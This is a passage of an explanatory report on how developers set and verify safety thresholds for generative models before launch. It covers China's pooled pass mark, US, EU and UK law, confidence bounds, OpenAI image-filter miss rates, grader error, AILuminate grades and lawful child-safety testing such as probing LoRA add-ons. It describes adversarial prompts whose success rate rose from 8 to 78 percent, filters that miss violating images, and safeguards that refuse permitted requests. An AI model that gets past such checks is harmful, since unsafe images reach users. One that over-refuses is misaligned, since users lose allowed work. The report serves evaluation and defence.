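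A 90 percent pass mark is in one respect stricter than it sounds, because the questions are meant to provoke bad answers. A model that fails one in ten of them will fail much less often with ordinary users. The standard also measures the model's output before any filter, so users of the finished product should see even fewer bad answers.

The larger problem is that the pass mark pools all 31 risks. The 2024 technical document on which the standard is based called for a sample of at least 1,000 questions. With a 90 percent pass mark, a model can answer 100 of 1,000 questions badly and still pass, and the pass mark doesn't limit how many of those answers concern the same risk.

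Suppose a provider's bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 on each of three risks: ethnic hatred, ethnic discrimination, and the promotion of violence, obscenity or pornography. If the model gives bad answers to all 150 of these questions and good answers to the other 1,850, it passes with a score of 92.5 percent.

This model would probably fail the refusal test. The bank of questions that a model should refuse must include at least 20 on each of the same three risks, which makes at least 60 in a bank of 500. If the model answers those 60 and refuses the rest, its refusal rate is 88 percent, which is too low to pass.

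A model that produces ethnic hatred whenever a tester tries to elicit it, but is perfect on everything else, would usually pass every test in the table. It would give 50 bad answers out of 2,000 and score 97.5 percent. In the refusal bank, it would answer 20 of the 500 questions and refuse 96 percent. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of those 20 questions, and the model can answer up to 15 and still pass. Because samples vary, it would fail about one time in twenty.

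Fabricated sexual images of real people get even less weight. The standard has no category for them. They might count as pornography, but as violations of the victim's rights they fall under misuse of likeness or violation of privacy. The main bank must include only 20 questions on each of those, and the bank of questions to refuse doesn't have to cover either. CSAM has no category either, and would presumably count as obscenity, pornography or other illegal content.

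A separate minimum for each serious risk would solve most of this. The standard already requires providers to cover every risk in the question bank, so they would only have to report the results for each risk separately. In practice, the gate may be stricter than the arithmetic suggests, because Chinese officials have also put their own questions to models during filing. It may also be looser if officials can't fully enforce the stricter measures. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how far they can while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

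Besides the question banks, the standard requires a provider to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and have written procedures for recognising each of the 31 risks. The provider must check a random sample from every proposed source of training data, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After an important update, it must carry out a new in-house assessment.

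### The United States

No federal law requires a developer to test a generative model for hate, sexual exploitation or skewed portrayal before releasing it. The following federal duties begin once an image exists. Criminal law forbids making or possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), including computer-generated images that look like a real child. A company that learns of such material on its service must report it to a national clearing house, but it doesn't have to search for it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request.

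Hateful output is harder to regulate because the First Amendment protects most hateful speech. Courts would probably strike down a federal law that barred a company from launching a chatbot because it wrote racist essays. The company is still free to hold the chatbot back because of them.

State laws go further in a few places. Since January 2026, Texas has banned developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. This covers a dedicated nudification app but not a general image generator with poor filters, which has other purposes. The EU's ban can cover both because it includes output that a company could foresee and failed to guard against. The Texas law still gives developers a reason to run a release gate, since a company can use substantial compliance with NIST's generative AI profile as a defence.

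California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it. But the assessments they must summarise concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a report can be complete without covering hate, exploitation or representation failures. Another California law covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop these chatbots from showing sexually explicit images to users the operator knows are minors. This duty is continuous, so the measures must be ready at launch, but the law lets operators decide how to test them.

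### What the law leaves to the developer

The law treats only one of the three failures, sexual exploitation, as a reason to keep a general-purpose product off the market, and EU law does so most clearly. The EU's maximum fine is the same for CSAM and NCII, so a company that sells an image generator there now has good reason to set launch thresholds for both.

The law blocks a launch over hateful output only indirectly. The EU and Britain make some companies consider illegal hate in their risk assessments, and China counts hate towards a pooled score, but none of them sets a separate limit on the rate of hateful output. The developer still has to decide how much is too much, including for vile but lawful speech.

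Of the three kinds of failure, the law regulates representation least. Europe's 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct certain harmful biases, but it explicitly doesn't oblige them to look for those biases. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems do require checks for bias, but they mainly concern uses such as hiring, and the amendment postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. China's standard comes closest to a test, with at least 450 questions on discrimination. But it scores each answer separately, so a model that drew every judge as a man could get a perfect score.

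## Setting a threshold and testing whether it is met

Outside China, the law rarely sets a maximum failure rate for generative models. A company that wants an absolute threshold has to choose one itself and then show, with a limited number of test prompts, that the model stays below it. How low to set the threshold depends mostly on how bad the failure is, but lower rates take more tests to verify, and some thresholds that sound sensible would take millions.

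### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers send an image model 300 prompts and get no violations. The model may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, it would have about a 74 percent chance of getting through all 300 prompts without a failure. If the rate were 1 percent, that chance would be only about 5 percent, so statisticians call 1 percent the 95 percent upper confidence bound. Bounds calculated this way fall below the true rate at most one time in twenty.

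If n independent tests produce no failures, the upper bound p on the failure rate is the rate at which there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n once n is above about 30. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the formula for early drug trials, where doctors may see no side effects because they have treated few patients. They also rearrange it to calculate how many patients a trial needs. A developer can use it in the same way to calculate how many prompts to test.

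| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.75 million |

No row would reach zero, however many the table had. "Zero tolerance" can therefore describe only how a company responds to a failure. The company can promise to stop a launch if the model produces a single sexual image of a child, however many other results are clean, but it can't promise that the model will never produce one.

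OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that people create more than 3 billion images a week with the company's image models. Even a failure rate of one in a million would mean more than 3,000 failures a week.

A rule that allows no failures can also block good models. With a limit of 0.1 percent and a test of 3,000 prompts, a model with a true failure rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of passing. Even a model with a rate one-tenth of the limit would be blocked about a quarter of the time. With 15,000 prompts, testers could allow eight failures and still rule out a rate of 0.1 percent, and the model with a rate of 0.05 percent would pass about two times in three. A developer with a small test must either accept sometimes blocking a model that meets the limit or choose a looser limit.

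All these numbers assume that the tests are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to 300, because a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well. The same applies to repeating a prompt. If testers run 300 prompts ten times each and the model nearly always responds to a given prompt the same way, their 3,000 clean results rule out failure rates above about 1 percent, not 0.1 percent.

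### Adversarial prompts and ordinary use

Safety testers mostly use adversarial prompts, which they write to provoke violations. A developer can convert a failure rate on those prompts into a rate for ordinary use only if it knows how often real users send similar requests. If one request in 10,000 resembles the test prompts and the model fails on 1 percent of those, the result is one violation per million requests. Failures on innocent requests add to that rate. Before launch, a developer can only estimate the mix of requests from its earlier products, and a new function may attract different users.

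Even test prompts meant to imitate real use can give a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would see unsafe output. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025. With all safeguards on, 2.9 percent of the results were unsafe on prompts from human red teamers, and 6.8 percent were unsafe on prompts meant to reflect real-world scenarios. OpenAI picked the real-world examples from across its safety categories, so they presumably included many more risky requests than everyday traffic does. Neither figure is a good estimate of the rate for ordinary users.

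Real attackers adapt to the model in front of them, so the failure rate on a set of adversarial prompts isn't a worst case. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the company PRISM Eval, whose software repeatedly revised prompts to make them more effective. Their success rate rose from 8 percent to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds. A threshold therefore means little until the developer says which prompts it applies to and how much effort went into making them effective.

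### Violations that get past the filters

Once a product has filters, the public sees only the violations they miss:

harmful output shown = violation rate × share of violations missed

OpenAI published both parts of this calculation for an image generator it released in April 2026. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports tests of instant mode, which draws the picture straight away, and thinking mode, which reasons about the request first and can search the web. OpenAI used adversarial prompts across all its safety categories and counted how many of the violating images each layer of filters would have caught. One layer checks the prompt, and the other checks uploaded images and the finished picture.

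| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0% of images) | 464 (6.7% of images) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3% of violations) | 357 (76.9% of violations) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2% of violations) | 222 (47.8% of violations) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1% of violations) | 406 (87.5% of violations) |
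| Missed by both | 27 (3.9% of violations) | 58 (12.5% of violations) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

After filtering, the two modes have almost the same rate of violating images, but for different reasons. Instant mode produced violating images more than three times as often as thinking mode, but the filters caught nearly all of them. Thinking mode produced fewer because OpenAI had trained the model to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture. The filters missed a larger share of its violating images, perhaps because the violations were subtler.

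A gate on only one part of the formula would give the wrong answer here. If OpenAI required 95 percent recall from its filters, thinking mode would fail, even though it lets through no more bad images than instant mode. If it capped the model's own violation rate at 10 percent, instant mode would also wrongly fail. The end-to-end figure is the right one for deciding what users may see. The separate figures still help to judge what would happen if the filters broke. On these prompts, instant mode would then show a violating image about 22 times in 100 and thinking mode about 7 times.

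A developer can't calculate the combined miss rate of its filters by multiplying their separate miss rates. In instant mode, the image layer missed 12.7 percent of violations and the prompt layer missed 22.8 percent. If their mistakes were independent, about 20 of the 685 images would have got past both layers. Instead, 27 did, because an image that gets past one filter is somewhat more likely to get past the other. Two filters trained on the same examples could share many more misses.

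If the launch rule had been "less than 1 percent of adversarial prompts may lead to a violating image", both modes would have passed on their measured rates. They would have failed if the company had to demonstrate a rate below 1 percent, because the 95 percent upper bound is about 1.2 percent for 27 failures in 3,112 images and about 1.04 percent for 58 in 6,944. The bound for thinking mode should be somewhat higher, because OpenAI got so few violations from the first 3,112 prompts that it ran the same prompts again to collect more. A written threshold has to specify whether it applies to the measured rate or the upper bound, or the company can choose the more convenient reading afterwards.

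OpenAI doesn't say which policies the 85 missed images broke, so a reader can't tell how serious they were.

### Testing whether a new model is worse

OpenAI published results for each policy for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* compares two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0. Across all the adversarial prompts, 1.09 percent led to an unsafe image reaching the user with Sunburst, 1.41 percent with Flare and 1.64 percent with Images 2.0. OpenAI concluded that the new models generally did as well as Images 2.0 or better, and that "minor regressions are not statistically significant".

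It based this on the exact McNemar test, which compares two models on the same prompts. The test uses only the discordant results, where one model fails and the other doesn't, because the rest don't help to decide which model is worse. If the models are equally safe, each is equally likely to be the one that fails in a discordant result. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. By convention, a result is statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

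If all n discordant results go against the new model, then p = 2 × (½)ⁿ. The factor of two is there because the test also counts an equally uneven split in the other direction. Five results give p = 0.063 and six give p = 0.031, so a regression needs at least six discordant results to be significant. If one result favors the new model, the regression is significant only if the new model fails on at least eight prompts that the old one handled safely.

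OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts or unsafe images for each policy, but only some counts are consistent with the percentages. For example, unsafe images for extremism reached the user for 2.56 percent of prompts with Images 2.0, which is one in 39. The counts below are inferred from the percentages, and the real ones could be multiples of them.

| Policy | Prompts | Unsafe images shown by Images 2.0 | By Sunburst | By Flare |
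|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sexual content | 193 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 245 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

If there were 39 extremism prompts, unsafe images could rise with a new model from none to five, or almost 13 percent, and the test would not detect a significant regression. The two new models' perfect scores are also weak evidence, because with no failures in 39 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 7 percent.

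For sexual content, Sunburst's rate was 0.52 percent and that of the older model, Images 2.0, was 2.07 percent, or one image against four on the inferred counts. Even if Images 2.0 also failed on the prompt Sunburst failed, the models would differ on only three prompts, all in Sunburst's favor, and p would be 0.25. The improvement could easily be due to chance. But if the results had been reversed, OpenAI could have dismissed a fourfold increase in unsafe images as insignificant on the same grounds.

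Wrongdoing is the only policy on which the new models let more unsafe images through than the old one. One or two extra images in 245 are no reason to stop a launch, but they don't show that the models are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges that the sample size for each policy affects the precision of its results and that its automated labels may be wrong.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) advises against using the exact version of the test. The exact version is supposed to raise a false alarm up to 5 percent of the time, but in the paper's calculations the rate was barely above 3 percent even with 100 pairs. A test with such a low false alarm rate also misses more real differences. The paper recommends the "mid-p" version, which subtracts from p the probability of the exact split observed. Five discordant results, all in one direction,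 then give p = 0.031, which is below the 5 percent threshold. This is an easy improvement, but 39 prompts would still be too few for a good test.

OpenAI also made many comparisons at once without adjusting for their number. Two new models and ten rows of results give 20 comparisons of unsafe images shown, so up to one could look significant by chance. The usual correction would require a p-value below 0.0025, which takes at least ten discordant results in one direction. That correction is a poor choice for a safety gate because a false alarm takes a few days of human review, while the stricter test would let larger regressions through.

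The bigger problem is that a significance test assumes the models are equally safe until the data show otherwise, so a developer who tests few prompts will nearly always pass. Drug regulators deal with a similar problem by asking for proof of non-inferiority. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest increase it would accept, and the new model passes only if the upper confidence bound on the increase is below that margin. A small test then makes it harder to pass, not easier.

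Such a test needs more prompts. Suppose the margin is one percentage point, the two models are equally safe, and their results differ on 2 percent of prompts. The developer then needs about 1,240 prompts for an 80 percent chance of passing, over six times as many as the sexual content row seems to contain. For a margin of half a point, the developer needs about 5,000. Running that many is practical for automated tests of a few serious policies, though probably not for every policy in every language.

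### The price in refusals

Stricter safeguards also block requests that the policy allows. OpenAI measured this trade-off for the GPT-4o image generator in March 2025 with two scores, "not_unsafe" (the share of results that did not break the policy) and "not_overrefuse" (the share that did not refuse an allowed request). It tested the generator first with only the prompt and image filters, then with an extra layer in which the chat model could refuse to start generating an image.

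| Test prompts | Not unsafe: filters only | Not unsafe: refusals added | Not over-refused: filters only | Not over-refused: refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Human red teaming: erotic content | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.912 | 0.884 |
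| Human red teaming: violence, abuse and hate | 0.914 | 0.952 | 0.917 | 0.795 |

On the human red teamers' prompts, the extra layer cut unsafe results from 4.5 percent to 2.9 percent but raised over-refusals from 5.9 percent to 14.4 percent. OpenAI shipped the product with the extra layer. Over-refusals were most common for violence, abuse and hate, where the system refused about one in five allowed requests. This is unsurprising, since a war painting or a history poster can closely resemble something the policy forbids.

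The real-world row looks much better, with each measure changing by only 0.3 points, but ordinary users send far more allowed requests than forbidden ones. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests seek a forbidden image, and the 0.3-point changes apply to each kind of request. The extra layer would then stop three unsafe images and block about 3,000 allowed ones. Many users would accept that tradeoff if the three were sexual images of real people, but hardly anyone would if they were slightly gory cartoons.

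No formula can determine how many refusals are acceptable to prevent one violation, but a developer can make that decision openly by setting a maximum for both refusals and violations. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't include over-refusal rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the safeguards on the newer generators block acceptable requests.

### When the grader is wrong

In large tests, measured violation rates usually depend on an autograder, which can miss real violations and flag acceptable outputs. When violations are rare, incorrect flags can easily outnumber correct ones.

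Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 100 of them, or 1 percent, are violations. The autograder catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of the acceptable outputs. It will flag 90 real violations and 198 acceptable outputs, for a measured violation rate of 2.88 percent. A similar effect may explain why Google's reviewers attributed most of Gemini 3 Pro's apparent losses to false positives and mild cases.

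A developer that knows both error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the autograder have labelled. In terms of violations, the correction is:

true rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (share of violations caught − false-flag rate)

In the example, that is (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), which gives the correct 1 percent. But the result is very sensitive to the developer's estimate of the false-flag rate. An estimate of 2.5 percent would give a violation rate of 0.43 percent, and an estimate of 1.5 percent would give 1.56 percent. People would have to label about 3,000 acceptable outputs to measure the false-flag rate to within half a percentage point. For a rare and serious failure, it is usually better to have people check every flagged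 output, which removes the false flags instead of estimating them.

Checking the flagged outputs doesn't reveal the violations that the autograder missed. If the autograder catches only three quarters of all violations, a clean result on n prompts gives an upper bound of 4/n on the violation rate, instead of 3/n. Medical trials have the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

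For Images 2.0, OpenAI had its grader judge each image ten times and used the consensus. This reduces random errors, but it doesn't help when the grader consistently fails to recognise a kind of violation. If the filters also wrongly accept such an image, it isn't among the 27 or 58 missed images, because OpenAI counted it as safe. Only people checking a random sample of the images counted as safe would find it.

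Grader errors can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models both break the policy on 2 percent of prompts, but the grader catches 90 percent of the old model's violations and only 70 percent of the new one's, perhaps because the new model's are subtler. Leaving false flags aside, the measured rates are 1.8 and 1.4 percent, so the new model looks safer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest error that remains after correction can make the wrong one look better. It therefore advises developers to justify using the same calibration for both. A developer that calibrated its grader on last year's model can't assume that the calibration holds for a new one.

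The wording of the grader's instructions also affects its verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave several AI judges a safety policy and then a reworded version that three human annotators had confirmed meant the same thing. Rewording alone reversed up to 9.1 percent of the verdicts, on top of those that changed when the judges were rerun. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one reversed between 32 and 71 percent, almost all in the expected direction, so the verdicts did depend on the policy.

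Weng and colleagues tested judgements of AI agents' actions, not of hateful text or sexual images, so the effect may differ in size for those. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, reversed no more verdicts after rewording than when it was simply rerun. But a 9-point swing would be bigger than any regression in the Google cards, and a developer that edits its grader's instructions between testing two models may mistake the effect of the edit for a difference between the models.

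### A public benchmark with grades

Companies mostly set their own thresholds, so outsiders have trouble comparing models. AILuminate, a public benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons and the AI Verify Foundation, gives all models the same kind of test and grades the results. It covers twelve kinds of hazard, including hate, sexual content, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation. According to MLCommons, it has more than 24,000 prompts per language, half public for practice and half secret for the official test.

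| Grade | Responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

Only the top grade has an absolute threshold. The others depend on a reference rate from small open models, with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ghosh and colleagues set this rate at the worse score of the two models that do best on the benchmark, so these grades become harder to earn as small models get safer. If the reference rate is 2 percent, a model can break the rules in 240 of 12,000 responses and be graded Good, or in 120 and be graded Very Good. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk.

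The grades for individual hazards are more useful for a launch gate than the overall grade, but each is based on fewer prompts. If the 12,000 secret prompts were spread evenly, each hazard would have 1,000, and a model with one violation would be exactly at the 0.1 percent limit for Excellent. The upper bound on its true violation rate would be almost 0.5 percent. Even with no violations, the upper bound would be 0.3 percent.

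Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help people without technical training answer questions such as whether to release a system. They also acknowledge that the error in a result can span more than one grade. Most of that error comes from the automated evaluator, which they designed to miss as few violations as possible, even if that meant many false flags. Because the evaluator also overcounts the reference models' violations, much of the error cancels out in the relative grades. It doesn't cancel out for Excellent, which has a fixed threshold of 0.1 percent, so false flags alone could keep a very safe model from the top grade.

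In June 2026 the English safety test was still at v1.0. A French test had been released as v1.1 in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). A separate test of resistance to jailbreaks was at v0.5, a draft, although MLCommons had planned to release v1.0 in early 2026. MLCommons says the draft's evaluator makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions, which would include most launches.

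MLCommons tested 39 models with jailbreaks, and each scored lower than it had on the ordinary safety test. No system had earned an Excellent on either test when MLCommons published its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good in normal use, but that every model did worse under attack.

AILuminate can therefore serve as an outside check on how a chatbot handles hate and sexual exploitation, but it can't replace a developer's own gate. Its safety test uses single text prompts with text answers, so it won't detect problems that build up over a conversation or appear in a picture. It also doesn't cover bias, so it can't serve as a gate for representation failures.

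### Writing the threshold before testing begins

A developer can avoid many of these problems by setting the rules in writing before anyone sees a result. One example is the risk that an image editor will make a sexual image of a real, identifiable adult. The numbers used here are illustrative, and a developer might reasonably choose stricter ones.

1. Define the failure and what to count. Here, testers count finished images that reach the user. The definition should include examples of doubtful cases, such as swimwear and medical pictures, so that nobody has to settle them after seeing the score.
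2. Specify the exact model and filters. The launch decision depends on the finished product, but testers also record how the model does without its filters.
3. Choose the prompts, the limit and the confidence level. A developer that wants 95 percent confidence of a failure rate below 0.1 percent on adversarial prompts could use 6,300 distinct prompts and allow two failures. A model with a true rate of 0.02 percent would then pass about 87 percent of the time.
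4. Set a limit on over-refusal with a separate set of allowed requests. With 1,000 requests and at most 12 refusals, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 2 percent.
5. Choose a margin for regression against a fixed earlier model, and require the upper bound on any increase to stay below it.
6. Freeze the grader and its instructions. People check every output it flags and a random sample of those it doesn't, and they label enough outputs from the new model to measure the grader's errors on it.
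7. Decide what happens after a failure. Staff investigate each one before launch, even if the total is within the limit, and if engineers change the model or its filters, testers start again with new prompts. They also record every attempt and limit the number, because a model exactly at the 0.1 percent limit has about a 5 percent chance of passing each time. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 40 percent.

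## Testing for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual sexual images

A threshold like that depends on testers trying to make the model fail and counting how often they succeed. For CSAM they usually can't, because making such an image is a crime in most countries, even as a test. In the United States and some other places, the attempt is illegal whether or not it works (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation without Generation*). A developer whose image model refused all 3,000 test requests for abuse images could still have committed an offence with each request.

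Developers therefore test safety indirectly, by checking things such as the training data, refusals and filters. When a company reports that an image model met its child safety thresholds, those thresholds probably apply to these indirect measures. Even strict thresholds of this kind don't show how often a determined user would get an abuse image, which is the rate that matters most.

Testers can lawfully make sexual images of adults with volunteers, but neither a person nor a filter can determine from a picture whether its subject consented.

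### Legal protection for testers

Britain has created a legal route to direct testing. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, makes it a crime to possess an AI image generator made for producing CSAM. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the Act also lets the Secretary of State permit certain organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing what a model can do.

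Before that, testers had no such protection. One speaker in the House of Lords debate on the amendment warned that developers and safety organisations risked prosecution if they created illegal images during a test (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). When the government announced the plan in November 2025, it said the testing would also cover extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

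Nobody is authorised under the Act until ministers use the power it gives them, and a company or charity outside the permitted group can still face prosecution.

The United States had no comparable defence in mid-2026. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* explains that US law forbids red teaming with CSAM, even simulated material, and the company supports bills that would give developers more protection. In April 2026 the company made broader proposals for child-protection law in *Introducing child safety blueprint*. In July, *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, still described prompting a model for such images as a violation of US law, even when researchers do it only to find out what the model was trained on.

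Without authorised testing, offenders are likely to be the first to find out that a model can produce abuse images. But a test that finds a fault also creates such images, which somebody has to look at, store and destroy. The number can be small if the launch rule allows no failures, because testers can stop at the first confirmed one. A model that fails 5 percent of the time would produce it after about 20 attempts on average. Only a model that almost never fails would go through the thousands of attempts needed to establish a low rate, and it would produce few such images or none.

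### What developers can test without making the image

Testing naturally starts with the training data. LAION-5B, an open index of more than five billion images and captions from the web, helped train early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained links to more than 3,000 suspected items of CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the index, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then many people had downloaded models trained on the old index, and the cleanup did not change those models.

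Thiel relied partly on hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* directs developers to lists of these fingerprints from NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, and to a matching service from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. Hash matching can't find an image that nobody has reported yet, so developers add classifiers, which estimate how likely a new image is to show abuse.

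According to research that Suriyakumar and colleagues cite, filtering the training data doesn't fully prevent AI-generated CSAM, because a model can combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it learned from adult pornography.

Developers can test those two abilities separately. One test checks whether the model makes sexual images of adults, and the other whether it makes realistic pictures of children in ordinary scenes. Both are lawful in most places. If the model can do both, the developer should assume that it could combine them, and either rely on other safeguards or remove one ability. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes a version of the second approach. The company, which makes video generators, screens its training data to keep out sexual content involving adults as well as minors. These tests can't establish whether a model will produce sexual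 images of children, because a model with both abilities may still refuse to combine them, and users can retrain an open model to add the one it lacks.

Refusals are easier to test, provided that testers disconnect the image generator. They can then record whether a chatbot tries to pass a request for an abuse image to the generator, without any image being produced. For models that only write, testers can count refusals directly, as xAI does with requests for help making or distributing CSAM. A lawyer should still check the test design, because written material can count as CSAM in some countries, including Canada.

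Output filters are harder to test because a proper test needs real examples of what they have to catch. A company can't lawfully collect those itself, so it needs an authorised body that already holds them. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent arrangement in which a trusted body such as NCMEC would keep a secure set of verified images. Developers would send it their filters, and it would return the results broken down by type of content and by group of children. Researchers already use similar systems to study private medical records.

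A developer can combine the separate results into a rough estimate:

share of requests that yield an abuse image = share that get past the refusals × share that the generator draws × share that the output filter misses

In most countries, nobody can lawfully measure the middle term, which is how often the generator complies, so a cautious developer sets it to 1. If the refusals let through 1 percent of forbidden requests and the filter misses 10 percent of abuse images, then an estimated 0.1 percent of such requests would get an abuse image past both safeguards. This estimate assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but the failures of the filters on ChatGPT Images 2.0 were not quite independent.

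### Judging a model without generating anything

In July 2026 researchers at MIT and Thorn, an American child-safety nonprofit, announced a method that gives some evidence about the generator itself. According to the paper by Suriyakumar and colleagues, the method detects whether somebody has specialised a model for CSAM with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that changes how a generator behaves. Offenders make and exchange LoRAs for this purpose, some aimed at a particular child, while hobbyists share harmless ones on sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. The researchers' announcement, carried in WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, describes the method more broadly, as a test of whether a model can produce CSAM.

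The generators in the study start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges. The method, called Gaussian probing, makes use of this:

1. Testers attach the add-on to the generator and feed it random noise, without a written prompt.
2. They run the noise-removal steps and record the activity in a few internal layers of the network.
3. They average the recordings over the steps and then over many samples of noise. The result is a list of numbers that describes how the generator behaves with the add-on attached.
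4. A classifier, trained on add-ons of known types, decides from those numbers which type this one is.

The list of numbers is Φ = (1/m) Σ H̄(νⱼ) for m samples of noise ν₁ to νₘ, where H̄(νⱼ) is the average internal activity for one sample. The method never turns the numbers into a picture. It works only if an add-on trained on abuse images shifts the internal activity differently from one trained on, say, landscapes.

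Suriyakumar and colleagues chose not to search for inputs that separate the types better than random noise does, because such inputs might lead the model towards making CSAM and a court might see the search as evidence of intent to make it.

They first tested Gaussian probing on lawful material, using 1,000 add-ons they had trained on ordinary pictures and 1,000 they had trained on adult pornography. A simpler method that uses only the add-on's raw numbers sometimes did better, but largely because it recognised the collections of pictures used in training. It was also easier to fool. The researchers disguised add-ons from Civitai with a simple mathematical change that doesn't affect their behaviour. The simpler method's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random sexual add-on higher than a random ordinary one, then fell from 0.920 to 0.832. Gaussian probing's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.924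 to 0.943.

For the main test, authorised organisations gave the researchers access to add-ons specialised for CSAM, but the add-ons and the underlying images never left those organisations. The classifier had to distinguish these add-ons from about 1,000 ordinary and adult ones from Civitai, and it detected all the CSAM add-ons.

| Base model | CSAM add-ons tested | Caught | 95% upper bound on the share missed |
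|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% |

The bounds, calculated as for any test with no failures, show that 18 successes prove little. The evidence is even weaker if a few offenders made most of the add-ons. Suriyakumar and colleagues are careful not to claim near-perfect detection in real use, although the announcement includes the phrase "100 percent accuracy".

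False flags matter more for a site that wants to use the method. The classifier wrongly flagged under 1 percent of ordinary add-ons for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.21 percent for FLUX. It also flagged roughly 2 to 4 percent of adult add-ons, though the makers of some of the flagged ones may have used CSAM.

Civitai reports that users train hundreds of thousands of new add-ons in a single month. Suppose a site receives 100,000, of which 100 are specialised for CSAM. At a false-flag rate of 1 percent, the method would catch the 100 but also flag about 1,000 harmless add-ons, or about 4,200 at the FLUX rate. The law forbids reviewers from settling doubtful cases the usual way, by looking at what the model makes. They would have to judge from the add-on's description, its sample pictures and the uploader's history, or hold back everything flagged and let the makers appeal.

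The method offers little yet to a company launching a new image generator. It detects what an add-on has changed, and Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether anything similar would work on a base model alone. It doesn't cover abilities that arise when users combine add-ons or merge models, and the researchers tried no form of evasion other than the disguise. It is much better suited to a hosting site deciding whether to publish an upload. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a project supported by Britain's AI Security Institute, addresses the same problem.

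Testing a generator without producing any output could also help investigators. Where a generator is illegal only if somebody specialised it for CSAM, they have to prove that somebody did. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that such a test could provide this evidence without exposing them to the images.

### Thorn's Safety by Design commitments

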